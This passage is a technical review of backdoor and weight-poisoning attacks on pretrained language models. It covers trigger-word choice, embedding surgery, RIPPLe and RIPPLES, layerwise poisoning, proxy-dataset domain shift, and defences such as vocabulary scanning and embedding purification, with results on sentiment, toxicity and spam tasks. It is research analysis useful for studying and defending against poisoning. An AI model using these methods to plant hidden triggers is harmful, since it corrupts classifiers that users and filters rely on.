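A word can be rare in the attacker's proxy data and common in the victim's. For example, the name "Vince" is unusual in film reviews, but it is so typical of legitimate mail in the Enron emails that Kurita and colleagues found it with an automatic search for words that indicate non-spam.

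Suppose an attacker used "Vince" as a trigger and the victim fine-tuned on Enron. Every email containing "Vince" would update the name's embedding using the correct label. If the attacker's target class were spam, thousands of legitimate emails could train the model against the backdoor, and any backdoor that survived would cause false alarms on clean test data. If the target were non-spam, the victim's data would strengthen the association the attacker wanted. The effect of a vocabulary mismatch therefore depends on which labels the word occurs with, as well as how often it occurs.

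Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite common triggers but did not test this. Later results conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, grouped triggers by their rarity in the fine-tuning data and found that rarer ones survived better. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) instead planted nine triggers of different frequencies in one model, fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews, and counted how many insertions it took on average to change a prediction:

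| Trigger | Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| had | 2,040 | 2.52 |
| already | 256 | 3.16 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |

The most common word was the most effective trigger, but effectiveness showed no steady trend with frequency among the others. The nine words also differ in meaning, so the test does not isolate the effect of frequency. With "the" as the trigger, the model still classified 94.2% of clean reviews correctly, even though the word occurs about five times per review. Its presence alone evidently did not activate the backdoor, and something else, such as the position of the inserted copies, may have mattered.

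A trigger word's frequency matters less when nobody fine-tunes the model after poisoning. In *BadNL* (2020), rare words had a slight advantage, but triggers of most frequencies had an attack success rate of almost 100%.

In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing one. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoors pass to the student more easily when their trigger tokens are frequent in the distillation data, whereas rare triggers are preferred for fine-tuning. This makes sense because the student has to learn the backdoor from examples, while a fine-tuned model already has it and can only lose it. In these comparisons, the attacker chose the triggers from the same dataset that the student later learned from, so the results do not show what happens when the attacker guesses the dataset wrongly.

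A trigger that works well on one victim's data may work poorly on another's. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, the string "oqc" needed 1.00 insertions on Twitter data and 3.09 on Amazon reviews. Real but unusual words were more consistent. Of nine, "serendipity" worked best on both datasets and "emollient" worked worst. The paper suggests that fine-tuning affects strings like "oqc" less predictably because they have no settled meaning. The texts in the two datasets also differ greatly in length, so vocabulary is not the only possible cause.

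### The layers that read the trigger

Even if the trigger's embedding doesn't move, the backdoor can fail because fine-tuning changes the layers that process it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the trigger's push toward the target class is the inner product u·v, where v is its embedding and u represents the effect of all the later layers. Fine-tuning changes the push by

$$\Delta(u\cdot v) = \Delta u\cdot v + u\cdot \Delta v + \Delta u\cdot\Delta v$$

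If the trigger is absent from the victim's data, Δv is zero and only the first term remains. That term depends on everything the later layers learn from the victim's data. This is probably why a higher learning rate weakened the backdoor in the 2020 experiments even though the triggers were just as rare.

*Fine-mixing* includes a test that helps show where in a model different backdoors are stored. Its defence, embedding purification, finds the 200 words whose embeddings changed most relative to their log frequency and restores their original BERT values. The study combined this with pruning, which sets some weights to zero before retraining on the 64 clean sentences. Pruning alone left every backdoor on SST-2 with an ASR of 100%. When purification was added, backdoors planted by ordinary poisoned training kept an ASR of 100%, but the average for the three that relied on specially prepared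 embeddings fell to about 11%.

If the restored embedding rows included the trigger's row in each case, ordinary poisoning had taught the shared layers to respond to the trigger's original embedding, while the other attacks depended on the altered embedding. A backdoor learned by the shared layers is more sensitive to differences between the poisoning and fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning on the victim's data changes those layers but may not change the trigger's embedding.

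### Embedding surgery

Embedding surgery exploits this by giving the trigger a vector that the victim's model should already treat as a sign of the target class. The attacker takes the vectors of ten words typical of that class from a model trained on clean data for the task, then averages them.

The method works best if the ten words are still associated with the target class in the victim's data. In the simplified model, the trigger's push is the average of the ten words' pushes. If each word starts with a push of 2 and fine-tuning reduces five of those pushes to zero, the trigger's push falls from 2 to 1, even though its embedding has not changed.

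The domain gap affects the choice of trigger words because an attacker without the victim's data has to choose them from proxy data, and sentiment vocabulary varies between subjects. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied this variation in reviews of different kinds of products. "Reliable" is praise for an electronic device but means little when applied to a novel, while "great" is positive in almost any subject.

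From this distinction, Kurita and colleagues conjectured that frequent words are more likely to be general signs of sentiment. They fit a simple classifier to word counts, take the weight w_i that it gives each word, and compute the score

$$s_i = \frac{w_i}{\log\!\left(\frac{M}{1+\mathrm{freq}(i)}\right)}$$

where M is the number of texts and freq(i) is the word's frequency in them. In a set of 10,000 reviews, a word with a weight of 2 and a frequency of 10 scores about 0.29. A word with only half the weight but a frequency of 2,500 scores 0.72, so the procedure prefers it.

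The selected words partly support the conjecture. "Great", "excellent", "best", "perfect" and "amazing" appear in the lists for IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. However, the Yelp list also contains "delicious", and the IMDb list contains "7", presumably from ratings out of ten. These two words are frequent in their own domains but are not general signs of sentiment. Domain adaptation methods like the one Blitzer and colleagues extended look for words that are frequent in both domains. An attacker with only proxy data cannot check whether a word meets that condition.

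The formula also inflates the scores of words that appear in almost every text. For a word that appears in 9,900 of 10,000 texts, the logarithm is about 0.01, so even a negligible weight of 0.02 produces a score of 2. This may explain why the list for Ling-Spam, the proxy dataset for spam, includes "of", "the", "in" and several punctuation marks.

### How much the surgery contributes

At the victim's default settings, the sentiment backdoors have LFRs so close to 100% that removing a component would reveal little. Kurita and colleagues therefore tested variants of embedding surgery for a victim who fine-tunes on SST-2 with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. A clean model has an LFR of 6.3% at these settings.

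| Method | Full data | IMDb proxy | Yelp proxy | Amazon proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery only | 38.6% | 30.1% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| BadNet with surgery | 50.7% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 57.2% |
| Surgery after RIPPLe | 34.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% | 35.3% |

In the first row, the attacker only replaces the trigger embeddings, with no poisoned training. This raises the LFR to about five or six times that of a clean model. Using proxy data lowers the LFR by 6 to 9 points. The three proxies give nearly the same result, as one would expect if most of the benefit comes from words that signal praise in all three.

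Adding ordinary poisoned training makes the choice of proxy dataset matter much more. It raises the LFR by 24.5 points with Amazon and 5.6 with Yelp, but lowers it slightly with IMDb. This fits the idea that the shared layers are more sensitive to differences between datasets than the trigger's embedding is, although each figure comes from a single reported result.

Performing the surgery after RIPPLe does worse than full RIPPLES, which reaches at least 50% with every dataset. This is probably because RIPPLe trains the later layers to respond to one embedding, which the surgery then replaces. If the surgery comes first, training can adapt the layers and the embedding to each other.

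BadNet with surgery has an LFR of 57.2% with the Amazon proxy, higher than the 50.7% with the victim's own data. Neither the replacement words nor the poisoned training can explain this alone. Surgery by itself works better with the victim's data, and so does BadNet without surgery, which has an LFR of 39.5% with that data and 14.7% with Amazon. The Amazon reviews may help because they are longer than SST-2's short passages, so the trigger has to outweigh more text. But IMDb reviews are longer still, and IMDb was the worst proxy.

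Chance may account for much of the difference. The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, about half of them negative, so each LFR has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of test sentences alone. The 6.5-point gap is about twice the standard error of a difference between two such rates, before allowing for variation between training runs. Amazon was also the best of three proxies, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

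A proxy could also beat full data without any error, because BadNet does not use the victim's dataset to reduce gradient conflict. RIPPLES does, and its LFR was higher with full data (63.1%) than with Amazon (55.8%).

### Company names as triggers

An attacker who wants to make reviews of a particular company look positive has to use the company's name as the trigger rather than an arbitrary rare string. Kurita and colleagues tested this with the names Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. Using RIPPLES, they achieved an LFR of 100% on SST-2 with 92% clean accuracy.

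They ran this experiment only with full data knowledge and on film reviews, which seldom mention software or chip companies. A victim who fine-tunes on technology reviews or financial news would have many accurately labeled examples containing "Nvidia", both positive and negative. The result shows that a real name can serve as a trigger, but it doesn't show that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning on text from the domains where people are most likely to discuss the company.

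Names may also consist of several vocabulary entries. BERT splits "Enron" into "en" and "ron", and fine-tuning on the victim's data can change the embeddings of these pieces when other words contain them. This need not weaken the backdoor much. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, short strings made of two or three pieces needed no more insertions on average than single-piece strings, on either Amazon or Twitter data.

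### Changing only the trigger's embedding

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, create a backdoor by changing only one row of the embedding table. They start with a working classifier, insert the trigger into texts, and adjust only the trigger's embedding until the classifier assigns those texts to the target class. They keep the vector at its original length to make it less conspicuous. Predictions on texts without the trigger stay the same, so clean accuracy does not reveal the change.

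Yang and colleagues' "data-free" version uses passages from Wikipedia in place of reviews. They support it with a theorem stating that if a trigger works on every possible sequence of words, it works on every dataset. This is true, since any dataset is a subset of the possible sequences, but it does not show that such a trigger exists or that an attacker could find it from a sample of Wikipedia. The attacker also needs a classifier for the task, which someone must have trained on labelled data.

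To test backdoors in models that a victim fine-tunes, Yang and colleagues used SST-2 and IMDb in all four combinations of poisoning and fine-tuning data. Their ASR excludes texts already in the target class, so it is the same measure as LFR.

| Attacker's data | Victim's data | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 100% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.8% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 98.3% |

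In the last combination, the BadNet baseline fell to 34.6%, so altering one embedding worked much better than ordinary poisoning of the whole model. This agrees with the gradient account, since a rare trigger's embedding stays fixed and the later layers still perform the same task. But both datasets are film reviews, so the experiment does not test a large change of vocabulary. Yang and colleagues did not test the data-free version with later fine-tuning, so their claim to need no task data is unproven for poisoned pretrained models.

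The clear drops occurred in a separate experiment in which the victim used the altered classifier without further training. When the attacker optimised the embedding on labelled film reviews from SST-2, the ASR was 95.9% against an IMDb classifier and 73.1% against an Amazon classifier. Wikipedia passages worked better, although they were unrelated to the task, with ASRs of 98.6% and 99.9% respectively.

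Yang and colleagues attribute the drops to text length. SST-2's training texts average 10 words, compared with 79 for Amazon and 234 for IMDb, while the Wikipedia passages used for sentiment had 300. A trigger embedding strong enough to outweigh the other words in a 10-word text may be too weak in an 80-word one. When they varied the length of the Wikipedia passages, those under 50 words worked well against SST-2 but poorly against Amazon and IMDb, while passages of more than 200 words gave an ASR above 90% on both Amazon and IMDb.

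The drop was smaller on IMDb than on Amazon, although length alone would predict a larger one. This may be because the experiments insert one trigger per 100 words, so an average IMDb review receives about two. In any case, a proxy can match the victim's task and still be a poor choice because its texts are too short.

### Scanning the vocabulary for triggers

The properties that help a rare trigger survive fine-tuning also make it possible to find. Kurita and colleagues propose inserting each vocabulary word into a sample of texts, computing its LFR, and plotting that against the word's frequency in a large corpus of books. A rare word that almost always changes the prediction to the same class is suspicious. For BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and a sample of 100 texts, the scan requires about 3 million classifications, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. The victim can run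 it on their own data after fine-tuning, without a proxy.

On poisoned SST-2 and OffensEval models, the triggers formed a distinct group with low frequencies and much higher LFRs than other rare words. On Enron, the separation was less clear because the attack was weaker and the triggers had lower LFRs. The emails are long, and the attack inserts 30 trigger words into each, so a scan that inserts a single copy could miss a trigger that works only when repeated. Kurita and colleagues tested the scan only on models poisoned with full data knowledge. A backdoor built with a poor proxy dataset might be both weaker and harder to find.

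Embedding purification, a defence in *Fine-mixing*, uses word frequency differently and needs a trusted copy of the original model for comparison. It would detect a large change to one embedding even if the vector kept its original length. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid this defence by keeping the change to the trigger's embedding small. Against this attacker, they combined purification with their main method, which replaces a random selection of the poisoned weights with the original ones and then fine-tunes the model. The combination still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 to 22%.

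A scan of single words can miss a trigger of several words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a language model that agrees with a user's wrong answer when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Each word may have no effect alone, and a vocabulary of 30,000 entries has 900 million ordered pairs, far too many to test by inserting each one into a sample of texts.

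## Same task, different domain: sentiment and toxicity

In their 2020 experiments, Kurita and colleagues used more than one proxy dataset each for sentiment and toxicity, but only Ling-Spam for spam. Sentiment and toxicity therefore allow the most detailed comparison of proxy datasets.

### Results at the default settings

At the victim's default learning rate of 2e-5, an unpoisoned model has an LFR of 4.2% and an accuracy of 92.9%. Each cell below shows the LFR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

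| Attacker's data (victim uses SST-2) | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (full data) | 100% (91.5%) | 100% (93.1%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| IMDb | 14.5% (83.1%) | 99.8% (92.7%) | 100% (92.2%) |
| Yelp | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.4%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| Amazon | 100% (91.4%) | 100% (92.2%) | 100% (92.4%) |

In eleven of the twelve cases, the backdoor works almost every time. RIPPLe's 99.8% with IMDb means one failure in about 430 negative sentences. Poisoning with restaurant and product reviews worked as well as poisoning with the victim's own film reviews, though a real difference in strength might not show up when rates are this close to 100%.

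The exception is the BadNet baseline with IMDb, at 14.5%. This is higher than the clean model's 4.2%, but the difference may come from ordinary errors rather than a weak backdoor, because the poisoned model misclassifies 16.9% of ordinary sentences. If it makes errors equally often on positive and negative sentences, it labels about 17% of negative sentences positive without any trigger. The 14.5% should be compared with this model's own error rate on untriggered negative sentences, which Kurita and colleagues do not report.

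The low accuracy also suggests that the poisoning damaged the pretrained weights themselves. If the model had only forgotten the backdoor, it would have done well on the victim's task, but after three passes through SST-2 it was still almost 10 points worse than a clean model.

Domain shift had a more regular effect in the toxicity experiments than in the sentiment experiments. The clean toxicity model had an LFR of 7.3% and a macro F1 of 80.2.

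| Attacker's data (victim uses OffensEval) | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (full data) | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Jigsaw | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
| Twitter | 79.5% (77.3) | 87.1% (79.7) | 100% (80.9) |

With a proxy dataset, BadNet lost 20 to 25 points and RIPPLe lost 13 to 20, but RIPPLES lost at most 3.3. The embedding surgery in RIPPLES prevented most of the loss. This fits the idea that a rare trigger's embedding depends less on the match between datasets than the shared layers do.

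The change of domain did not generally hurt clean performance. Three of the six models poisoned with proxy data have a higher F1 than the unpoisoned model, with BadNet with Jigsaw a full point higher, and a fourth is half a point below it. The attacker's data include many correctly labelled toxic comments, so poisoning also trains the model further on the victim's task. A victim who chose among downloads by F1 could pick a poisoned one. Kurita and colleagues write that RIPPLe and RIPPLES reduce clean performance less than BadNet on every task, but with Jigsaw, BadNet has the highest F1 of the three.

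### Results under harsher fine-tuning

In the harsher setting, the victim uses a learning rate of 5e-5 and 8 examples per update. The higher learning rate weakens the backdoor more than the smaller batch does. For RIPPLES with full data, the LFR was 65% with the higher learning rate alone and 99.7% with the smaller batch alone. With both changes, a clean sentiment model has an LFR of 6.3% and an accuracy of 90.9%.

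| Attacker's data (victim uses SST-2) | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (full data) | 39.5% (89.5%) | 50.5% (90.2%) | 63.1% (90.7%) |
| IMDb | 10.3% (76.6%) | 29.6% (89.8%) | 52.8% (90.1%) |
| Yelp | 25.5% (87.0%) | 14.3% (91.3%) | 50.0% (91.4%) |
| Amazon | 14.7% (82.3%) | 10.3% (90.4%) | 55.8% (91.6%) |

Except where rates reach 100%, every proxy does worse than the victim's own data, by 7 to 13 points for RIPPLES, 14 to 29 for BadNet and 21 to 40 for RIPPLe. The choice of test sentences gives each rate a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the differences among RIPPLES's three proxies are too small to rank them with confidence.

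Some of the lower figures again come from models whose backdoors may no longer exist. RIPPLe's LFR with Amazon is only 4 points above the clean model's. BadNet's LFRs with IMDb and Amazon are below those models' overall error rates on clean sentences (23.4% and 17.7%). With Yelp, BadNet's LFR of 25.5% is about twice its overall error rate, so the trigger probably still has an effect. If it had none, nearly all of the model's errors would have to be negative sentences classified as positive.

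RIPPLe is meant to improve on BadNet, but it does worse with both Yelp and Amazon. The Amazon result means little because neither backdoor clearly works. The 11-point gap with Yelp is about four times its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. RIPPLe may do worse because its penalty, which is based on an inaccurate gradient, restrains the backdoor during poisoning without protecting it during fine-tuning. BadNet has no such penalty, and its lower clean accuracy suggests that it changed the model more.

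Each proxy is the best for one method and the worst for another. IMDb is best for RIPPLe and worst for BadNet, Yelp is best for BadNet and worst for RIPPLES, and Amazon is best for RIPPLES and worst for RIPPLe. If some datasets were much better stand-ins for SST-2 overall, their order would probably be more stable across methods. RIPPLe's better result with IMDb is consistent with the gradient account, since film reviews may give the best estimate of the gradient on other film reviews. However, Kurita and colleagues also tuned RIPPLe's penalty and number of steps on poisoned IMDb data, which could also favour IMDb.

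For toxicity, the clean model's LFR nearly doubles under the harsher settings, to 13.9%, and its macro F1 is 79.3.

| Attacker's data (victim uses OffensEval) | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (full data) | 56.7% (78.3) | 64.2% (78.9) | 100% (78.7) |
| Jigsaw | 57.1% (79.9) | 65.0% (79.6) | 81.7% (79.2) |
| Twitter | 49.6% (79.6) | 66.7% (80.4) | 91.3% (79.3) |

Under harsher fine-tuning settings, the gap between poisoning with full data and poisoning with a proxy dataset grows for RIPPLES, from at most 3.3 points to 18.3 with Jigsaw and 8.7 with Twitter. It almost disappears for BadNet and RIPPLe. BadNet lost 42.5 points with full data but only 17.1 with Jigsaw, which left the two about equal. Harsher fine-tuning therefore widens the gap for RIPPLES on both tasks, but not for BadNet or RIPPLe on toxicity.

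Each LFR here includes toxic texts that a clean model would have missed anyway. A clean model catches 86.1% of the toxic texts. Of those, RIPPLES with Jigsaw makes the model miss about 79% and BadNet with Twitter about 41%, assuming that the trigger never makes the model catch a text it would otherwise miss. Most of the reported percentages match whole numbers of texts out of 240. If that is the size of the toxic test set, RIPPLe's advantage with Twitter over Jigsaw comes from four texts, and the RIPPLES advantage comes from 23.

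RIPPLES with full data kept an LFR of 100% on toxicity but only 63.1% on sentiment. The toxicity attack inserts three triggers per text instead of one. The victim also trains for fewer steps on toxicity. Three epochs at a batch size of 8 take about 5,000 steps on OffensEval, which has about 13,000 training tweets, and about 25,000 steps on SST-2, which has about 67,000 training passages.

### Why IMDb and Yelp gave different results

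The term "domain" covers differences between review datasets in vocabulary, text length, labeling method, and size. Kurita and colleagues changed all of these together when they changed the proxy, so their experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one. We can still ask which might explain why BadNet had an LFR of 14.5% with IMDb and 100% with Yelp.

Vocabulary predicts the opposite result, since IMDb shares SST-2's subject and Yelp does not.

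The two proxies do not differ in their labelling rules either. The labels in IMDb, Yelp and Amazon all come from reviewers' ratings, whereas hired annotators judged the passages in SST-2. All four datasets label only clear praise or criticism, at least in their two-class versions.

Length is a more plausible cause because IMDb's reviews are the longest, with more than 20 times as many words on average as SST-2's texts. A single "cf" is a small part of such a review, so the model might need more training to learn to respond to it. But once a model has learned to respond to one trigger among hundreds of words, the trigger should easily outweigh the other words in a ten-word text.

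Dataset size could matter because an attacker training on a small dataset has to repeat examples. IMDb has 25,000 labelled training reviews, and the attacker trains on them in batches of 32. BadNet's 1,250 steps therefore cover the dataset 1.6 times, or 6.4 times if the true number of steps was 5,000. Yelp is large enough that the attacker need not repeat a review. Repetition encourages a model to memorise its training data, which could harm its performance on other text. Kurita and colleagues found that training BadNet for longer lowered its clean accuracy on IMDb by more than 2 points.

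However, none of these properties explains the results on other models. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the default experiment on XLNet, BadNet had an LFR of 94.9% with IMDb and 50.5% with Yelp. The datasets were the same, but Yelp was now the weaker proxy. Yang and colleagues got an ASR of 94.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.7% when they ran BadNet on BERT with IMDb as the proxy for SST-2. They fine-tuned on poisoned data for three passes, so repeating IMDb reviews does not by itself cause the failure.

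Yang and colleagues' attack differed from the original. They used one trigger word instead of five, started from a classifier already trained on clean data, and kept the version of the poisoned model with the best ASR on validation data. They may also have used a lower learning rate for the victim, since 1e-5 worked best for their clean SST-2 model. These choices could explain some of the difference in results, but probably not a rise from 14.5% to 94.2% together with a full recovery of clean accuracy.

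The 2020 BadNet model trained on IMDb most likely came from an unstable run. Its clean accuracy was damaged, and when Kurita and colleagues raised the poisoning learning rate to 5e-5 in the same study, training diverged on IMDb but not on the other datasets. The resulting model had an LFR of 100% only because it had lost the ability to classify, with an accuracy of 50.9%. The 14.5% figure is therefore poor evidence that one set of film reviews is a bad proxy for another, or that RIPPLe overcomes a domain gap that ordinary poisoning cannot.

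The harsher XLNet runs are less informative. BadNet and RIPPLe had LFRs between 10.5% and 15.1% with every dataset, compared with 12.9% for a clean model. Only RIPPLES left a working backdoor, with LFRs of 40.2% for full data, 36.4% for Yelp, 30.1% for Amazon and 28.3% for IMDb. Full data was again the most effective, as on BERT, but Yelp, the worst proxy for RIPPLES on BERT, was the best of the three here.

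The toxicity results are more consistent with a simple notion of similarity. OffensEval and the Twitter proxy both contain tweets, while Jigsaw contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The Twitter proxy gave the higher LFR in five of the six comparisons across methods and fine-tuning settings. Texts from the same source are similar in length, slang and punctuation, so these results still do not identify which property helps.

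### Poisoning every layer

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* tests domain shift in both directions, using each of two datasets as a proxy for the other. Comparing the two directions can show whether the loss depends on how different the datasets are or on which one the attacker has.

The study also introduces a stronger attack. Ordinary poisoning computes the loss from the encoder's last layer, and the study argues that this stores most of the backdoor in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. The layerwise method applies one shared classification head F to the output of every layer i and adds up the losses:

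$$L = \sum_i \left[ L_P(F(\hat h_i), y_T) + L_{FT}(F(h_i), y) \right]$$

Here ĥ_i is the layer's vector for a triggered text, h_i is its vector for a clean text, y_T is the target class, and y is the correct label. (The published equation swaps the two vectors, evidently by mistake.) Each layer must therefore learn on its own to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the lower layers of the poisoned model still responded to the trigger, and the LFR declined only in the top few layers. That check used full data, so it does not show which layers keep a backdoor when the datasets differ.

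For sentiment, the victim's learning rate is 1e-4, five times the attacker's. Each text contains one trigger, and the target class is negative, the opposite of the class chosen in 2020. For spam, the victim's learning rate is 5e-5. The study does not test RIPPLES.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
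| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Like the 2020 study, these results show that a high learning rate removes most of a BadNet or RIPPLe backdoor on SST-2, even when the attacker has the victim's data. Using IMDb as a proxy barely weakens these backdoors further, but their success rates with full data are already so close to the clean model's that they could hardly fall further. The layerwise backdoor is strong enough for a fair test, and using IMDb lowers its success rate on SST-2 by only 5.5 points. However, it also reduces clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 89.5% with full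 data and 90.5% with IMDb.

In the opposite direction, the layerwise backdoor loses 29 points. Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry for BadNet under gentler fine-tuning. Using IMDb as a proxy for SST-2 gave an ASR of 94.2%, while using SST-2 as a proxy for IMDb gave 34.6%. No symmetric measure of the distance between two datasets, such as vocabulary overlap, can predict this asymmetry, because its value is the same in both directions.

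Text length can, because a trigger trained in short texts may have too little influence in long ones. To test this, the layerwise study inserted more triggers into each IMDb review:

| Triggers per IMDb review | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 14.5% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 17.5% | 55.7% |

The rates for one trigger match those of the models poisoned with SST-2, the short proxy, so this test appears to measure backdoors built from that dataset. With ten triggers, the layerwise backdoor works about as often on IMDb as the full-data version does on SST-2. The backdoor evidently survived the victim's fine-tuning, but a single trigger was too weak to reveal it. After the victim has deployed the model, an attacker can correct for this kind of mismatch by inserting more triggers.

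Still, the test has no unpoisoned classifier for comparison, and ten meaningless strings in a review might confuse that classifier too, which would account for some of the increase. RIPPLe gained only 6 points, so for that method something besides length must have weakened the backdoor.

The spam results are just as lopsided. With the layerwise method, poisoning with Enron works nearly as well as poisoning with Ling-Spam against a model fine-tuned on Ling-Spam, but poisoning with Ling-Spam is almost useless against a model fine-tuned on Enron. A two-word trigger, such as "cf bb", did better from Ling-Spam to Enron, with an LFR of 32.2%, but the study's explanation for this is speculative.

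The amount of fine-tuning is a serious alternative explanation for the spam results. Ling-Spam contains fewer than 3,000 messages and Enron more than 30,000, so the same number of passes takes about a tenth as many steps on Ling-Spam. The backdoor may survive there because the victim fine-tunes too little to remove it. Fine-tuning length cannot explain the asymmetry in sentiment, where the victim takes about 6,300 steps in the easy direction and 2,300 in the hard one.

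### Later tests on other models

*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* repeats the comparison between SST-2 and IMDb on larger models. It uses clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds triggers only to texts that already belong to the target class, so the labels remain correct. Between 800 and 1,500 such texts were enough for an ASR above 95% at release.

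The study tests three kinds of trigger: the rare string "mn", a fixed sentence about watching a film, and a particular sentence structure. It also compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the ASR after the victim fine-tunes on SST-2.

| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning, SST-2 | Full fine-tuning, IMDb proxy | LoRA, SST-2 | LoRA, IMDb proxy |
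|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Rare string | 45.8% | 77.6% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| BERT-large | Sentence | 77.3% | 68.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| BERT-large | Structure | 88.0% | 67.9% | 98.4% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Rare string | 44.7% | 13.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Sentence | 27.5% | 9.4% | 100% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | Structure | 79.2% | 58.5% | 97.9% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | Rare string | 36.0% | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
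| LLaMA-7B | Sentence | 99.7% | 14.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B | Structure | 92.3% | 47.2% | 98.6% | 70.9% |

Under full fine-tuning, the victim's own data gave the higher ASR in eight of nine cases, with averages of 66% for SST-2 and 43% for IMDb. Its advantage on LLaMA ranged from 2 points with the rare string to 85 with the sentence. The exception was the rare string on BERT, where the proxy data gave an ASR 32 points higher. The two datasets were the same in all nine cases, so their properties alone cannot explain this reversal.

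With LoRA, the proxy makes almost no difference to the rare-string trigger, as expected if the victim leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. The sentence-structure trigger still loses 19 to 28 points. This loss probably comes more from an existing mismatch between the two datasets than from fine-tuning erasing the backdoor. A model that learned the structure in long IMDb reviews has to recognise it in short SST-2 passages, while "mn" is the same token in both. The clean SST-2 data may also contain similar sentence structures with other labels, which would train the model against the backdoor.

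The same study uses short passages from film reviews as a proxy for customer reviews of products, which differ in subject but are similar in length. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR was higher than with the IMDb proxy for SST-2 in seven of nine cases, and on LLaMA the ASR for the rare string was 99.6% instead of 33.7%. This would fit the idea that length matters more than subject, but the customer-review dataset has only a few thousand sentences, so the victim's training was again much shorter.

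*PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) tested domain shift on a different task, topic classification. It used news articles from AG News and tweets from TweetTopic as proxies for each other. The model was RoBERTa-base, and the victim fine-tuned it with LoRA. The attack alternates between training the encoder on poisoned data and training LoRA weights on clean data, as the victim would likely train them.

| Attacker's data | Victim's data | Clean model | BadNet | Layerwise | PETA |
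|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TweetTopic | 0.6% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| TweetTopic | AG News | 4.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 98.8% |

Simulating the victim's training helped, but even BadNet flipped the classification of more than 95% of triggered texts in both directions. These rates are evidence that a trigger can work in a new domain. But because LoRA updates only 0.5% as many weights as the model contains, they provide little evidence about whether the trigger would survive full fine-tuning there.

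Cheng and colleagues conclude in their survey that attacks under domain shift often fail to resist catastrophic forgetting. This is true of BadNet and RIPPLe at high learning rates, where the attacks also fail with full data, but not of the default sentiment runs or the LoRA experiments. For toxicity, Hong and Wang used OffensEval only with full knowledge of the victim's data, and the layerwise and clean-label studies did not include the task, so the evidence on toxicity proxies still comes from the single runs of 2020.

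## Why spam detection is the hardest of the three tasks

Most of the 2020 attacks on sentiment and toxicity produced a backdoor that worked almost every time in a model that otherwise performed normally, but none of the attacks on spam filters did. The victim fine-tunes on the Enron emails, and the attacker wants spam that contains triggers to pass as legitimate mail. A clean model has an LFR of 0.4% and a macro F1 of 99.0. Each cell below shows the LFR, with clean macro F1 in brackets.

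| Attacker's data (victim uses Enron) | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (full data) | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
| Ling-Spam | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

Kurita and colleagues point out that RIPPLES with full data is the only attack that flips a large share of the spam while keeping clean performance close to normal. BadNet has the highest LFR, and attacks that use a proxy dataset have LFRs at least as high as those that use the victim's own data, but both have much lower F1 scores. RIPPLe with full data leaves no measurable backdoor, since its LFR is the same as the clean model's.

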